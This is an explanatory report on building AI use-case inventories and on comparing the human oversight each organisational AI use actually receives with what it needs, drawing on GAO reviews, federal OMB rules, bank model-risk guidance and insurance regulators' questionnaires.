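# AI use-case inventories and oversight gap analysis in organisations

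## What an oversight gap analysis is and where it comes from

An oversight gap analysis compares the human oversight that an organisation's uses of AI receive with the oversight they ought to receive. The organisation first lists those uses in an inventory. For each one, it determines how much a person decides or can change what results from the AI's output, and how much a person should. A use may receive too little oversight, as when a serious decision goes through with almost no human review, or too much, as when staff spend their days approving outputs that seldom matter.

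A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to assess motor claims, and company policy requires a claims handler to approve every denial. One morning the system sends a handler 400 proposed denials, and she clears them in four hours. That leaves 36 seconds for each, too little to open the photographs and the repair estimate, and she rejects almost none. The insurer also has a tool that labels scanned letters by type and date so that staff can search for them later, and a clerk must approve every label. At 20 seconds a letter, 1,200 letters take him six hours and forty minutes. A wrong label means somebody has to search again, whereas a wrong denial can leave a customer without the money to replace a car.

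The insurer's policy manual treats both uses alike, since a person approves each output. But the denials need far more checking than they get, and the labels need far less than they get.

Both halves of the example have real counterparts, though in separate organisations. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 AI systems in active use, based on interviews with people who build or run them. At one car insurer, the system automatically denies a simple claim if its confidence in the denial is high enough. An analyst decides the other cases, and customers can appeal. At a civil-society organisation that works on human rights, a tool splits PDFs into labelled segments, and the user checks each result before relying on it. The paper records the oversight that existed but draws no conclusion about whether it worked, and nobody has shown that the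 insurer checks too little or the human-rights group too much.

### Terms

An AI use case is a specific purpose for which an organisation uses AI in a specific process. If the insurer's staff use one language model both to draft marketing letters and to summarise medical reports for injury claims, that is one model with two use cases, and an error does far more damage in the medical summaries. Some bodies use the term more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, defines use cases as "specific challenges or opportunities that AI may solve", which includes plans as well as working systems. This matters for a gap analysis because a planned use has no oversight to measure yet.

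A use-case inventory is a maintained list of an organisation's use cases, with the same facts recorded for each. Three of those facts concern oversight:

- **Nominal oversight** is the oversight that policy or documentation prescribes for the use case.
- **Actual oversight** is what the use case receives in practice, and logs, observation or tests are the evidence for it.
- **Appropriate oversight** is what the use case should receive, given the law, the possible harm and what human review can achieve.

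The last condition is easy to overlook. Requiring a handler to approve each denial adds work and protects nobody if she cannot tell a good denial from a bad one using the file in front of her.

A use case is underprotected when its actual oversight falls short of the appropriate level. It is overprotected when actual oversight exceeds that level and the harm prevented does not justify the extra time or money. The insurer's denials are underprotected even though their nominal oversight may be right. According to Manheim and Homewood (2025) in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, this happens when designers include a person as a formality but build nothing into the system that lets that person's judgement affect the outcome, which leaves "a veneer of human oversight" over an automated process.

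Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which regulators and researchers often conflate. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for either policy and governance or review after the event. By their definitions, the handler who approves denials exercises control, and a manager who samples last month's denials exercises oversight. The everyday sense of oversight, which covers both, is more useful for a gap analysis because a firm can substitute one for the other. For example, the insurer could stop approving every label and check fifty a week instead.

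### Three modes and a four-step scale

Practitioners usually describe oversight by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. *AI Oversight Isn’t a Yes-or-No Question*, a post for insurance executives by the advisory firm Datos Insights, illustrates the three positions with insurance examples.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect, as when an underwriter reviews an AI's risk score before issuing a quote. This gives the firm a high degree of control but adds delay and takes staff time. With a human on the loop, the AI acts within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene. Datos Insights' example is software that repairs routine IT faults while an engineer watches the dashboards. This scales well but depends on well-chosen limits and monitoring that detects problems. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts within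 set limits and no person watches individual cases, as when a chatbot answers routine policy questions from start to finish. The firm therefore has to find faults by testing before launch. Datos Insights regards none of the three as right or wrong in itself and expects every insurer to use all of them.

The three modes are coarse. "In the loop" covers both a handler who can only accept or reject a denial and a radiologist who writes her own report with the AI's suggestions to hand. Jorgensen and colleagues ran into this problem. They had expected to find full automation and two in-the-loop types, one in which people could modify outputs and one in which they could only accept or reject them. In practice the two in-the-loop types were similar and at times overlapped. Some cases were clearly distinct because the user could retrain the system on updated data, or run it again, in the hope of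 a different output. The researchers therefore re-sorted the systems into four levels, based on whether a person can affect the final output and, if so, by what actions.

| Oversight level | What becomes of the AI's output | Example from Jorgensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It is the final output, and no person can change it | An older adult receives a computed physiotherapy risk score |
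| Conditionally autonomous | It becomes final if it passes a set check; otherwise a person decides | Confident denials of simple car claims go straight out; an analyst decides the rest |
| Human-approved | It takes effect only if a person accepts it | Credit officers accept or reject a loan recommendation |
| Human-led | A person may use it as one part of a larger piece of work | A radiologist looks at the regions the AI has flagged on an X-ray and writes the report |

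The levels and the modes overlap but do not match one to one. Human-approved and human-led uses both have a person in the loop, while autonomous uses mostly have the person out of the loop. A conditionally autonomous use changes mode from case to case. For example, high-confidence denials go through without human review, while doubtful ones go to an analyst.

The scale has no separate step for human-on-the-loop oversight. An engineer who watches a dashboard can stop the system, but usually too late to catch the output that has just gone out. A closely monitored use and an unmonitored one can therefore both count as autonomous, so an organisation that adopts the scale should record monitoring separately. The scale also ranks uses by who makes the final decision, not by how well they make it. Human approval at 36 seconds a file may protect customers less than conditional autonomy with a cautious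 threshold and an analyst who has time to read.

### The procedure, and how much stands behind it

Datos Insights' advice to insurers' chief information officers in 2026 is to start with an inventory and leave the choice of a governance framework for later. The procedure has four steps:

1. Catalogue the current and planned uses of AI.
2. Map each one against seven dimensions, among them regulatory exposure and how easily the firm can reverse a decision, to arrive at the appropriate level of oversight.
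3. Compare the appropriate level with the actual one.
4. Pick out the underprotected uses, where automation has outrun governance, and the overprotected ones, where needless approvals destroy the business case for automating at all.

The reasoning is that a yes-or-no view of oversight leads firms to adopt blanket rules, some so strict that the AI saves no money and others so loose that they create regulatory risk. Datos Insights expects the problem to get worse with agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions. Its example is a claims agent that takes in a loss notice, validates the cover, assesses the damage from photographs, looks for signs of fraud, calculates reserves and starts the payment. A single oversight level for the whole chain would hide differences between its risks, since a mistaken payment and a mistaken denial hurt different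 people.

The Datos Insights post tells readers to identify where actual and appropriate levels of oversight match, but it gives no method for establishing the actual level. In most firms, the policy is the easiest thing to look up. An insurer that took the actual level from its policy would record its denials as human-approved, find that they should be human-approved, and see no gap. It would have followed all four steps and still missed its worst problem if staff were approving denials without really reviewing them.

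The framework is a consultancy's advice, not a tested method. Krantz's post, *Human-AI Supervision Models for Insurers*, introduces a longer brief for the firm's clients and bases the framework on advisory work with insurers, research into emerging applications and industry best practice. Neither the post nor the brief's public summary cites a trial. The post refers to "the carriers deploying AI most effectively" without naming one or giving a measure of effectiveness, and it offers no evidence that insurers who run the procedure deny fewer valid claims or spend less on needless review. The steps are sensible enough, but they look like variations on older work, which supports them better than the post does.

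### Misuse and disuse

Researchers had described two opposite errors in how people use automation long before insurers had AI to oversee. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave these errors names that the field still uses. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of cases without a fault. Over 1,000 cases it will go off about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Operators learn to ignore it, even though it is correct in about 99% of cases. Parasuraman and Riley attribute the problem to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

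*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each error. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. Both errors can occur in the same kind of workplace. A US Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), summarises the research as showing that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

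These terms describe what operators do, whereas a gap analysis grades what an organisation has arranged, so they apply only loosely. The handler who waves denials through is plainly misusing the tool. The clerk who approves labels uses the tool exactly as his employer tells him to, so if anyone underuses it, the manager who wrote the rule does. Parasuraman and Riley have a further term, "abuse", for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they argue that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse. The term fits the claims department rather well, because someone gave the handler one morning for 400 files, and retraining her would not change that decision.

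Datos Insights cites none of this research in its post, so the connection may be no more than a likeness of ideas.

### Where inventories come from

Banks were the first to keep inventories, which listed their models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on faulty or misused models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, lists the model inventory among the core elements of such guidance.

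On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text, often cited as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they consider most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They now describe a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice". The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, though the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

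The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of scope, saying that both are new and changing fast. Banks must decide for themselves how to govern them, so a bank can follow the current guidance fully without keeping a list of its chatbots and agents. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

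A bank's inventory lists models rather than their uses, so it differs from a use-case inventory even for the models it covers. The agencies' own advice supports listing uses. They warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and they advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.

Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), issued in December 2020, requires each US civilian agency to list its current and planned AI use cases every year, except classified and sensitive ones. The agency must check its deployed systems against the order, including its nine principles for government AI, such as accuracy and regular monitoring. Within 120 days of completing the inventory, it must plan how to bring each inconsistent application into line or retire it. Agencies don't have to list research projects or AI inside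 common commercial products such as word processors.

In outline, this is already a gap analysis, but it looks only for shortfalls, so an agency whose clerks approved every output of a harmless tool would have had little to fix. It also compares uses with a set of general principles, without assigning an oversight level to each use.

Agencies began publishing their inventories in June 2022, according to the Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined for that fiscal year. Agencies must still publish inventories, but an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs them to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Department of Commerce's list is now called the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*. For now, only the vocabulary has changed, since the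 new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

For organisations outside banking and government, the general expectation that they keep an AI inventory comes from two voluntary documents published in 2023. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources in line with the organisation's risk priorities (item GOVERN 1.6). ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, implies an inventory indirectly. It has organisations document the data, tools, computing power and people behind their AI systems, which is hard to do without a list of those systems. Both documents use the system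 as the unit, so a firm that follows only them will list its language model once, however many departments use it.

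## Building the inventory

Whoever builds the inventory has to decide what counts as one entry before sending out questionnaires. A firm with a single entry for its language model has nowhere to record that one department checks the outputs and another doesn't.

### What counts as one entry

The candidates are the model, the system (the software product in which one or more models run), the agent and the use case.

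Lists of models suit the people who test models, and banks already have them. But one entry for a fraud-scoring model would cover both a claims team that phones the customer when the score is high and a payments team that lets a high score block the transfer. Lists of systems are the easiest to compile because IT and purchasing departments already keep records by product. They have the same weakness, and a vendor can also add an AI feature to a product that has been listed for years. A list of agents at least shows which software can act on its own, but one entry for an agent that does a whole chain of work, like Datos Insights' claims agent, can record only one oversight level.

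The use case is the right unit for a gap analysis because oversight depends on what people do with an output. Each entry should also name the underlying model and system, so that staff can sort the list by either. Otherwise, if a vendor replaces a model that six use cases share, the inventory won't show that all six have changed.

A written definition does not always settle what counts as one use case. The US tax service, the IRS, defines a use case as the application of an AI technique to meet a particular business need. In a March 2026 report on the IRS inventory, GAO found one entry for a tool that staff had developed to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units were now using the same tool to select audits by risk of noncompliance. IRS officials justified the single entry by saying that all three uses had a similar goal. GAO replied that separate entries would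 let the IRS assess the risks in each setting and decide whether each use was high-impact. GAO and the IRS also disagreed about an entry that combined a tool for translating computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. IRS officials called this one "scenario", although the team that owned the tools confirmed that the two worked independently.

For oversight purposes, GAO has the better argument in both cases. Each business unit may check the audit tool's choices more or less carefully, but a single entry can record only one answer. Translated code may end up running in a tax system, whereas a programmer reads the chatbot's answer and decides what to do with it. Splitting does create more work, since somebody has to write every entry and keep it current. A workable rule is to split an entry whenever its uses differ on an oversight question, such as who acts on the output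 or how easily someone could undo a mistake. Two offices that transcribe similar internal meetings with the same tool can share an entry.

These choices also make totals hard to compare. The IRS listed 10 use cases in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Most of the increase was real, since the agency started 84 of the 126 in 2023 or later. But the IRS also split some entries and deleted others that turned out not to involve AI. Federal rules changed too, requiring agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

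State bank supervisors have adopted the use case as a unit of assessment for part of their work, although federal guidance to banks still centres on models. Their national organisation, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework for examining AI in September 2026 (Legal 500, *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions*, 2026). It includes an optional worksheet for assessing a single use case. Alabama will draw on the framework in its bank examinations from 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

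### What to include

For scope, an organisation can borrow from the instructions that US agencies follow. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs the federal inventories, set them out in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies must list a use case at any of four stages:

- **Pre-deployment:** the agency is still developing or acquiring the AI.
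- **Pilot:** the agency has deployed it in a limited test.
- **Deployed:** the agency actively authorises or uses it in support of its work.
- **Retired:** it appeared in the previous year's inventory, and the agency has since stopped developing or using it.

A retired use stays on the list for one more year, and the agency may never reuse its identifier. This small rule is worth copying because it lets readers tell a use that ended from one that somebody forgot to carry over. An organisation that lists its planned uses can also decide on the right level of oversight before launch, when the process is easiest to change.

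Agencies must also include AI embedded in other software, and AI from vendors as well as their own. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes companies introducing AI capabilities to agencies that had set no requirement for AI. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which about a third of financial firms' reported use cases involved third-party implementation. It adds that a local subsidiary may run a system that its parent company chose and controls, and that a vendor may withhold details on grounds of security or intellectual property. An inventory should still list such systems and record which facts the vendor has withheld.

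An inventory with no lower limit could fill up with minor entries such as spelling checkers. Executive Order 13960 addressed this by exempting AI in common commercial products. OMB now names twenty kinds of common use that an agency may instead report collectively, once for the whole agency. Many are office chores, such as scheduling meetings, sorting email, summarising long reports, drafting documents and booking travel. The list also covers AI tools in word processors, face recognition that unlocks a phone, code generation, and the management of security controls for information systems.

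Collective reporting makes sense for unlocking phones but less sense for code and security controls, where oversight varies a great deal between offices. A programmer who reads every suggested line and one who accepts whole files unread would both fall under the same item. As a safeguard, OMB requires agencies to report any high-impact use individually, even if it is a common one. This works only if someone has already looked at the use and classified it correctly. A firm that wants to find gaps could keep the collective list but remove any item that lets AI change a live system or send something to a customer.

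OMB excludes from the inventory AI that is a component of a national security system or is used within the intelligence agencies. The Department of Defense does not have to report, but GAO worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities there, so an exempt organisation can still keep a list. OMB also excludes basic and applied research, unless the project's purpose is to develop an application for the agency, it has an approved agreement to move into operations, or its AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. Companies should copy that last exception, because a trial that affects real customers needs oversight even if it is called research. OMB tells agencies to include doubtful cases.

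The public sees only part of an agency's inventory. An agency may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but it may not withhold them to avoid embarrassment. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 use cases and had 107 on its internal list. Outsiders who judge an agency's oversight from its public inventory may therefore be seeing less than half of its AI use cases.

### Finding the uses

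Most inventories begin with a questionnaire, which federal agencies call a data call. It is cheap and reaches the people who know what the AI is for. It misses uses when respondents don't realise that a question applies to them or don't know that they are using AI.

Two omissions from the IRS's AI inventory show how AI from outside suppliers can go unreported. The agency's Criminal Investigation unit had several contracted AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases, and none were in the inventory as of June 2025. The officials responsible for the missing entries told GAO that they knew about the agency's AI governance process but not that it covered contracted AI. Neither the data calls nor the internal presentations had mentioned contracts or law enforcement. Some in Criminal Investigation also feared that an entry would expose sensitive work, so GAO suggested a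 brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for the unit. The inventory also omitted ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials didn't know that ID.me used AI in its service, so a better-worded questionnaire would not have led them to report it.

Procurement records can reveal AI uses that questionnaires miss. The simplest method is to search contracts for words such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". IRS procurement officials warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology, but an official who had tried keyword searches thought them feasible. As of May 2025, the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents and had no plan to do so, even though it had bought contract-management software with AI-enabled full-text search and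 the software was listed in the AI inventory. For new contracts, it is better to require vendors to disclose any AI, both at the outset and after later updates. OMB has directed agencies to require disclosure when appropriate.

Neither method will find an employee who pastes a medical report into a free chatbot, so an organisation also needs technical records. Network logs show which computers connect to known AI services. Access records show which staff sign in to which applications, and which programs hold keys to the firm's data. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example finds that 140 employees connected to a public chatbot last month, while only 25 have approved accounts. At least 115 people used it without an approved account. The firm now knows who they are, but it has to ask them whether they were summarising injury claims or planning a holiday. Logs also miss AI use on personal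 phones, and they usually miss AI inside approved software, because the traffic goes to the same vendor as before. Access records are more useful for finding agents, since an agent can't read a mailbox or issue a refund without credentials.

Shadow AI is AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval. Companies that sell software for detecting it have an interest in large estimates. GAO does not sell such software, and its IRS review documents two examples of AI that the central governance team had missed. They are not quite shadow AI in the usual sense, because somebody had signed a contract in each case. Two examples cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that AI can be missing from an inventory without anyone having broken a rule. A firm that looks only for employees who break rules would overlook such cases.

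Insurance regulators now want to know how insurers look for AI use. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, has developed a set of questions for examiners called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (originally the AI Systems Evaluation Tool). One exhibit includes questions on how an insurer discovers unsanctioned AI use and when a general-purpose tool becomes high-risk. Industry groups objected that these questions could reach routine productivity tools, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), but the drafters kept them. The industry is right that the questions add a burden, but an assistant that tidies emails can also draft a denial, and an insurer won't know whether its staff use it that way unless it asks them.

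### Owners and updates

Each entry needs a named owner who can change how the process works. At the insurer that would be the head of claims, since she decides how many files a handler gets in a morning. A data scientist may understand the model better but can't give the handler more time. The IRS similarly distinguishes use case owners, who are business leaders answerable for operations and outcomes, from the project teams that develop the AI. OMB's template is weaker here because its nearest equivalent is a field for an email address, and in the public version the agency may substitute an address for general inquiries.

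The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small firms, shows what can happen when nobody is clearly responsible for the inventory. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) found that the agency had not consistently reported its AI uses each year, as the law requires. Hansen, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, writes that the agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Officials had believed that they had no qualifying systems, though at least one was in use. The agency had an internal inventory in 2024 but never released it. Officials could not fully explain why, and cited poor documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. The agency released its first public inventory in March 2026, after OMB's deadline of 28 January. It listed seven uses, all in early development.

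GAO recommended that the SBA define roles and responsibilities and write down its procedures and key decisions, and the SBA agreed. An inventory should therefore record the owner's post as well as their name, so that the duty passes to the next person in the post when the owner leaves.

Owners also need to know when to revise an entry. An annual review is a sensible minimum, but entries can become outdated sooner. Under IRS policy, owners must add a use as soon as managers approve resources for it and update the entry whenever it becomes inaccurate, such as after a change of purpose, stage, risk or benefit. The policy has not ensured prompt reporting. GAO counted 43 uses that had begun before August 2022 but were not added to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Another 27 were added several months after they began, and 11 were added at least a year after. The IRS began work in November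 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing rules about what to list and the time it took to communicate them.

For a gap analysis, the list of triggers should include anything that could alter either the oversight a use receives or the oversight it needs:

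- another department starts to use the tool, or the same department puts it to a new purpose;
- the vendor changes the model;
- someone changes the confidence threshold above which outputs take effect without review;
- an agent gains access to another system;
- the workload or the number of reviewers changes.

Organisations could easily miss a change in workload, because the software, the policy and the nominal oversight all stay the same. If the insurer's handler gets 600 denials in her four hours instead of 400, her time per file falls from 36 seconds to 24. The vendor's changes are also hard to spot, because the buyer may never hear of them. Legal 500 reports that version 7.0 of the NAIC supplement has new questions examiners may ask about which material changes trigger fresh approval or validation, and how an insurer learns of changes to a model it bought.

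### What the federal form records about oversight

OMB's form has 23 general fields, though not every use has to answer all of them. They cover such things as the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its vendor, the data behind it and whether it involves personal information. Deployed uses that the agency has classed as high-impact must also answer nine questions about risk:

1. Has the agency tested the AI before deployment?
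2. Has it completed an impact assessment?
3. What are the potential impacts, and how did the agency identify them?
4. Has anyone reviewed the use independently?
5. Is there a process for monitoring performance, security, privacy and civil rights?
6. Do operators get sufficient and periodic training to interpret the output and act on it?
7. Is there a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm?
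8. Can an affected person appeal?
9. How has the agency consulted users and the public?

No field records whether a person approves each output. In one benefits office, software might recommend stopping a payment, and an officer must agree before anything happens. In another, the software might stop the payment itself, and an officer looks at the case only if the claimant appeals. Both offices could truthfully report testing, monitoring, trained operators, a fail-safe and an appeal process. Their entries could therefore match in all nine fields, even though the first use is human-approved and the second is autonomous. An agency might mention the difference in its free-text description of the outputs, but OMB does not ask it to. The inventory alone is therefore not enough to compare oversight levels across the government.

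The form is also poorly suited to finding excessive oversight. Agencies answer its nine questions only for deployed high-impact uses, while unnecessary approvals are probably concentrated among low-impact uses such as the insurer's letter labels. At best, the answers can reveal uses with too little oversight.

### The missing fields

Five more fields would fill most of the gap, and they should be recorded for every deployed use, whatever its risk. The table shows them filled in for the hypothetical insurer.

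| Field | Motor-claim denials | Letter labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do unaided | Propose a denial; it cannot send one | Propose a label; it cannot file the letter |
| Who can stop it | The handler, for one file; the head of claims, for the whole system | The clerk, for one letter; the records manager, for the whole system |
| Share of outputs reviewed | 100% | 100% |
| Time per review | 36 seconds | 20 seconds |
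| Reversibility | The insurer can pay later, but the customer may go weeks without a car | A clerk can correct the label in under a minute |

The two uses would look equally well protected if the inventory recorded only the share of outputs reviewed. The time per review raises doubt about how well the denials are protected, and this matters more than it would for the letters because denials are harder to reverse. The owner should also record the source of each figure, because an estimate from a policy manual and a measurement from the claims software should not be trusted equally.

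The inventory's field on stopping the AI should list both who can reject a single decision and who can switch the system off. A claims handler can reject one bad denial, but if she notices forty in a row, she needs someone who can switch the system off. Listing only a committee that meets monthly is not enough, because it can't act in time.

Insurance regulators have recently taken a similar approach. A presentation at the NAIC's 2026 summer meeting listed five considerations for judging the risk of a use case, including how much autonomy the system has and whether the insurer can test, challenge and override a third-party system, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026). Examiners using Version 7.0 of the supplement are to consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, and whether overrides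 happen and are recorded. They are also to consider the reviewer's experience and qualifications, and whether the insurer can show that the review process works, for example with override and escalation rates. According to Legal 500, examiners are to ask for supporting documents so that they need not rely on management's word.

A sixth field could record the reviewer's job and training, to address the question about qualifications. The inventory should also include measures such as override rates once someone has collected them, though they are harder to interpret than they seem.

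It is too early to say whether the supplement works. States began piloting the tool in March 2026, using it in examinations, financial analyses and more general inquiries (NAIC, 2026). The drafters planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the association's meeting in mid-November 2026. Its exhibits are optional for examiners, and nobody has yet published evidence that answers to these questions distinguish insurers with good review from those with poor review.

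Agents need two further fields, permissions and spending limits. The permissions field should record which systems the agent can read, which it can change, and whether it can contact people outside the firm. The owner should fill it in from the access records, because an agent's account often allows more than its task requires. For example, a claims agent that only needs to read policy details may run on an account that can also edit them. The firm then relies on the agent's instructions to prevent edits that a read-only account would block.

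Spending limits need both a cap per action and a cap over time. Suppose the insurer lets its agent pay claims of up to $1,000 without approval. If a fault makes the agent approve 300 claims overnight, the firm could pay out up to $300,000 without breaching the limit. A daily cap of $20,000 would stop the agent after twenty payments of $1,000. This gives the person who monitors the agent time to notice the fault, so the inventory entry should record who gets the alert when the agent reaches the cap.

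### Incomplete entries

Even a well-designed form can produce incomplete or inaccurate answers. Only five of 20 federal inventories for fiscal year 2022 were complete. GAO found that some left out basic facts, such as the stage of development, and that two included uses the agencies later decided were not AI. Only about 200 of the roughly 1,200 reported uses were in operation, so a gap analysis could have measured oversight in practice for roughly one entry in six. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as a correction, but GAO found that gaps remained.

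That evidence is old and comes from agencies that were new to the task. But by June 2025 the IRS had three years' practice, and GAO still found at least one quality problem in 62 of its entries. More than a quarter of the use cases had no expected benefit listed, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a life-cycle stage. The IRS had introduced quality reviews in 2024 but suspended them in early 2025 after losing governance staff. The review checklist had no step for confirming that an entry described a single use case.

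By May 2025 the governance team was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, while GAO suggested requiring key fields from the start. A long form gives busy managers a reason not to report, but an entry with only a name and contact details doesn't contain enough information to assign an oversight level. One compromise is to accept an entry once it gives the use's purpose, owner and stage and says what the AI may do unaided, and to set a date for the rest. The form should also let owners answer "unknown". If an owner writes "unknown" under time per review, the firm learns that it needs to measure this, whereas a blank might only mean that nobody read the question.

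## Finding out how much oversight each use actually gets

An owner who fills in the oversight fields from the policy manual records only nominal oversight. The insurer's manual requires a handler to approve every denial, but the firm can't tell from that rule whether she stops incorrect denials.

Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, described the same problem on the institute's podcast. A firm appoints someone to oversee an AI system and hands her two sheets of paper on errors, bias and fundamental rights. The firm can now tick a box to say it has instructed her, but to learn whether the instructions work, it would have to test whether she uses them as intended. Laux concedes that such testing is slow and costly, and that checklists are cheaper and easier to scale.

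He also points to studies in which people trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human catches very little. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Most firms can't observe this reduction directly, so they have to rely on questions, counts and tests.

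### Asking the people who run the system

The Fabric study, whose four-step scale was described earlier, shows how much a firm can learn from interviews. Over five months, Jorgensen and colleagues sent more than 80 invitations, posted notices to mailing lists and documented 20 deployed uses. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. Usually one researcher asked questions while another drew a flowchart of the workflow, which the practitioner corrected during the interview. The practitioner later approved a written summary. To place each use on the scale, the researchers asked whether a human can affect the final output.

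Of the 20 uses, four were classified as autonomous, four as conditionally autonomous, five as human-approved and seven as human-led. In the eight autonomous and conditionally autonomous uses, an output could become final without anyone approving it. Twelve of the 20 uses came from the public sector, six from companies and two from civil society. Eight were in health, and 14 involved personal or sensitive data.

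Drawing the workflow revealed facts that a questionnaire could easily miss. Some practitioners realised only halfway through the interview that their system contained more than one model. In the physiotherapy tool, one model turns a video of the patient's exercises into a moving skeleton, and a physiotherapist checks the result and can ask for a retake. A second model then writes the risk report, which nobody checks. The clinic could still have truthfully answered yes to a questionnaire that asked whether a human reviews the system's output.

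Most practitioners interviewed could not point to any best-practice guidance on governing AI, although they could name the regulations or standards of their own field. Some had no AI-specific governance when they built their systems. Those who had bought a system from a supplier had less control over how it worked, and the researchers worried that poor visibility between organisations would make failures hard to trace and correct. All four autonomous uses were subject to regulation, so the uses with the least human oversight had the strictest outside rules. This is not necessarily a fault, since one of the four blurs people in street photographs, and requiring a clerk to approve every blur would achieve little.

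The levels need some care because the "human" is not always a member of staff. The seven human-led uses include a family-court chatbot and a local-government chatbot, and in both the human in charge is the member of the public who asks the question. That person can ask again or request a member of staff, but the workflow has no step for staff to read the answer first. The autonomous group, meanwhile, includes a mental-health intake tool whose report a healthcare provider reviews with the patient. A firm that adopts the question should ask whether a member of staff can change the output before it affects anyone, and record customers' rights of appeal separately.

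The twenty uses were recruited through personal networks, research partnerships and Slack channels, so they can't show how common each level is. The researchers also couldn't verify what practitioners told them, and they note that most organisations want to appear compliant. The bigger limit for a gap analysis is that the interviews established who can change an output, but not how often anyone does. A credit officer who rejects ten recommendations a day and one who has rejected none all year both count as human approval, and a firm needs records to tell them apart.

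### Share reviewed and time per review

The easiest figure to get from records is the share of outputs that a person reviews before they take effect. This figure depends on what counts as a review. Software firms have some of the best records, because programmers submit each change as a "pull request" that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations and counts one as reviewed only if somebody other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than for the rest. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may have had more to do with who submitted the changes than with the AI.

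*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many such projects have a single maintainer, though, so the figure is a poor guide to how much review happens at a firm that requires it.

The firm also needs to compare the time reviewers have for each output with the time a proper check takes. Suppose the insurer's claims queue grows to 1,200 outputs a day, and its two reviewers each have six hours a day to check them. That gives them 36 seconds per output. If a proper check takes four minutes, they can check 180 outputs a day, or 15% of the queue. Checking everything would take 80 hours a day, which would require 14 reviewers. The insurer can do this calculation before it collects any logs, and if the hours fall short, full review is impossible even if the policy requires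 it.

The four-minute figure should come from timing experienced handlers on files where the firm knows the right answer. Averages can also mislead. If the two reviewers gave 135 files four minutes each and the other 1,065 files ten seconds each, the average would still be 36 seconds. The share of reviews that last long enough for a proper check is more informative, though it can still overstate oversight because the recorded time may include time not spent reading.

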